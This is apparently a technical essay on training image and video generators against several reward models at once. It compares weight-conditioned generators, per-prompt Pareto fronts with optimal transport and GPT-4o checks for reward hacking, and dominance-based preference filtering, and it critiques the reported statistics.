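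The soup's trade-off curve dips inward at its middle setting, the equal mixture. Using the 0.2 soup for half the prompts and the 0.8 soup for the other half would average 0.445 on ImageReward and 0.125 on VILA, better on both than the equal mixture. The blend's middle setting doesn't have this problem, but the blend still optimizes a weighted sum, so a developer has no reason to expect it to reach a compromise like D.

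In ParetoSlider, Golan and colleagues avoid keeping several generators by training one that takes the reward weights as an extra input. During training, they pick random weights for each group of images, normalise each reward within the group, and use the weights to combine the separate losses. The user can then move a slider, for example from photograph to sketch. Golan and colleagues report that this generator matches or beats ones trained separately for fixed weights. However, a weight of 0.5 doesn't set a fixed exchange rate between rewards, because the normalisation makes the rate depend on the images in each group.

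### A separate front for each prompt

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues build a Pareto front for each prompt and train the generator towards it. They first show that rewards can conflict. After 400 steps of training Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.27%, but the preference scores HPS and HP had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%.

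One paper argues that reward hacking happens because developers set the same target for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. In its formula, the target is a constant C, and training minimises C minus the weighted sum of rewards. But changing C has no effect on the gradient, so C can't cause the hacking. A better explanation is that a weighted sum has no stopping point, so training keeps raising the score after the images have stopped improving. A separate Pareto front for each prompt provides a stopping point.

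Their method has four main steps:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and the system saves the scores of those on the front.
2. During training, the system matches new images that fall short of the front to points on it, using optimal transport. This finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, where the cost is the squared distance between their scores. Training then reduces that cost.
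3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects the pictures for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the system removes the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.
4. Once the remaining scorers seem stable, the targets become newly generated images that dominate the current one, so the front can move outwards.

The squared distance also implicitly gives more weight to scorers whose scores vary more. For one prompt, scores from ICT, a prompt-fidelity scorer, had a standard deviation of 0.09, while HP's had one of 0.0006. Unless the developer rescales the scores, a typical difference in ICT adds (0.09/0.0006)², or 22,500, times as much to the squared distance as a typical difference in HP.

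In the main run, GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200, after the pictures became oversaturated and developed vertical stripes. It removed CLIP at step 600, after fine detail broke up. Statistics on the scores couldn't replace inspecting the pictures, because the averages and spreads showed no clear break and a measure of drift jumped for all four scorers at once.

The team measured success by the joint domination rate, which is the share of images that beat the original generator's on every score. The joint collapse rate is the share that do worse on every score.

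| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum (best of four for all-four gains) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 27.0% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Saved fronts, keeping all four scorers | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Saved fronts, removing weak scorers | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

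With all four scorers, the saved fronts produced almost as many images that were worse on everything as were better on everything. Removing the two weak scorers doubled the joint domination rate. The team reported weighted sums only for all four scorers, not for ICT and HP alone, so we can't tell from the table how much of the remaining advantage comes from the fronts. *Strong Reward Only*, which describes the same kind of method and reports the same headline gains, concludes that adding rewards doesn't alone prevent reward hacking and that scorer reliability is critical.

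The choice of strong scorers is open to question, though. The team created ICT and HP, as well as Pick-High, one of the two datasets used to rate all four scorers. On those datasets, ICT and HP predicted people's choices 87.6% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.9% for HPS and 60.3% for CLIP. The training prompts also came from Pick-High. The scorers might rank differently on an independent dataset.

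Even with the full method, about 80% of images improved on some scores and got no better on others. Their CLIP scores were higher than those of the original images only 43.6% of the time, although the average CLIP score rose.

Human judgements provide better evidence. Ten annotators compared images for prompts from a separate dataset, judging prompt fidelity and visual appeal. They preferred the full method to the original generator 76.3% of the time. The "near 80%" win rate in the paper's abstract is the highest of seven results, 79.6% against a weighted sum. The full method's lowest win rate was 61.3%, against training on HP alone. All seven percentages are multiples of 1/93, so each may rest on only 93 verdicts. In that case, the margin of error on the 61.3% would be about ten points either way.

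### When dominance can't decide

Dominance becomes rare as the number of criteria grows. With two random images and K independent criteria, the chance that the first image scores higher on all of them is 1/2ᴷ. The second has the same chance, so the probability that either dominates is 2 × 1/2ᴷ, or 2^(1−K). The last column shows the expected number of images on the front in a group of eight.

| Criteria | Chance that one of two images dominates | Images on the front, out of 8 |
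|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 6.7 |

With five independent criteria, a filter that removes dominated images would usually discard only one or two out of eight. Real criteria overlap, which makes it more likely that one image dominates another. Xu and colleagues had SDXL make eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, and about 43% of the possible pairs passed VisionReward's filter on five dimensions. Frequent ties on safety probably also raised that share.

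Splitting the dimensions more finely gave worse results. In the video experiment, filtering on nine dimensions gave a total score of 4.573. Requiring dominance on every subdimension gave 4.539, and requiring it on every question gave 4.514, about the same as ordinary DPO. To find 5,000 pairs under the stricter rules, the team had to accept smaller differences in total score, which weakened the training signal.

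Dominance can't decide between the four images from the first example at all:

| Method | Effect on images A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| Parrot | Learns from all four, including the unsafe image C |
| POCA | Removes none of them |
| CaPO | Finds no winner that isn't also on the lower front |
| VisionReward's rule, applied to the three scores | Accepts no pair |
| BalancedDPO | Prefers A and B to C, and C to D |

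Someone still has to choose a point on the front. A developer can choose openly by comparing several points, or let users choose with a slider. Otherwise a default, such as CaPO's equal average, determines the point. A slider is suitable for matters of taste but not for setting the limit on harm.

Scoring errors can also put bad images on the front. Suppose an oversaturated picture mistakenly gets 0.95 for aesthetics and zero for both fidelity and safety. No image in the example has a higher aesthetic score, so none dominates it, and Parrot would learn from it. An equally weighted sum would give it 0.32, far below the other four. Under dominance, one wrong top score is enough to keep a picture on the front, however bad its other scores are, and each extra scorer adds another chance of such an error. A minimum score on each criterion would exclude this picture, but the developer would have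 to set those minimums.
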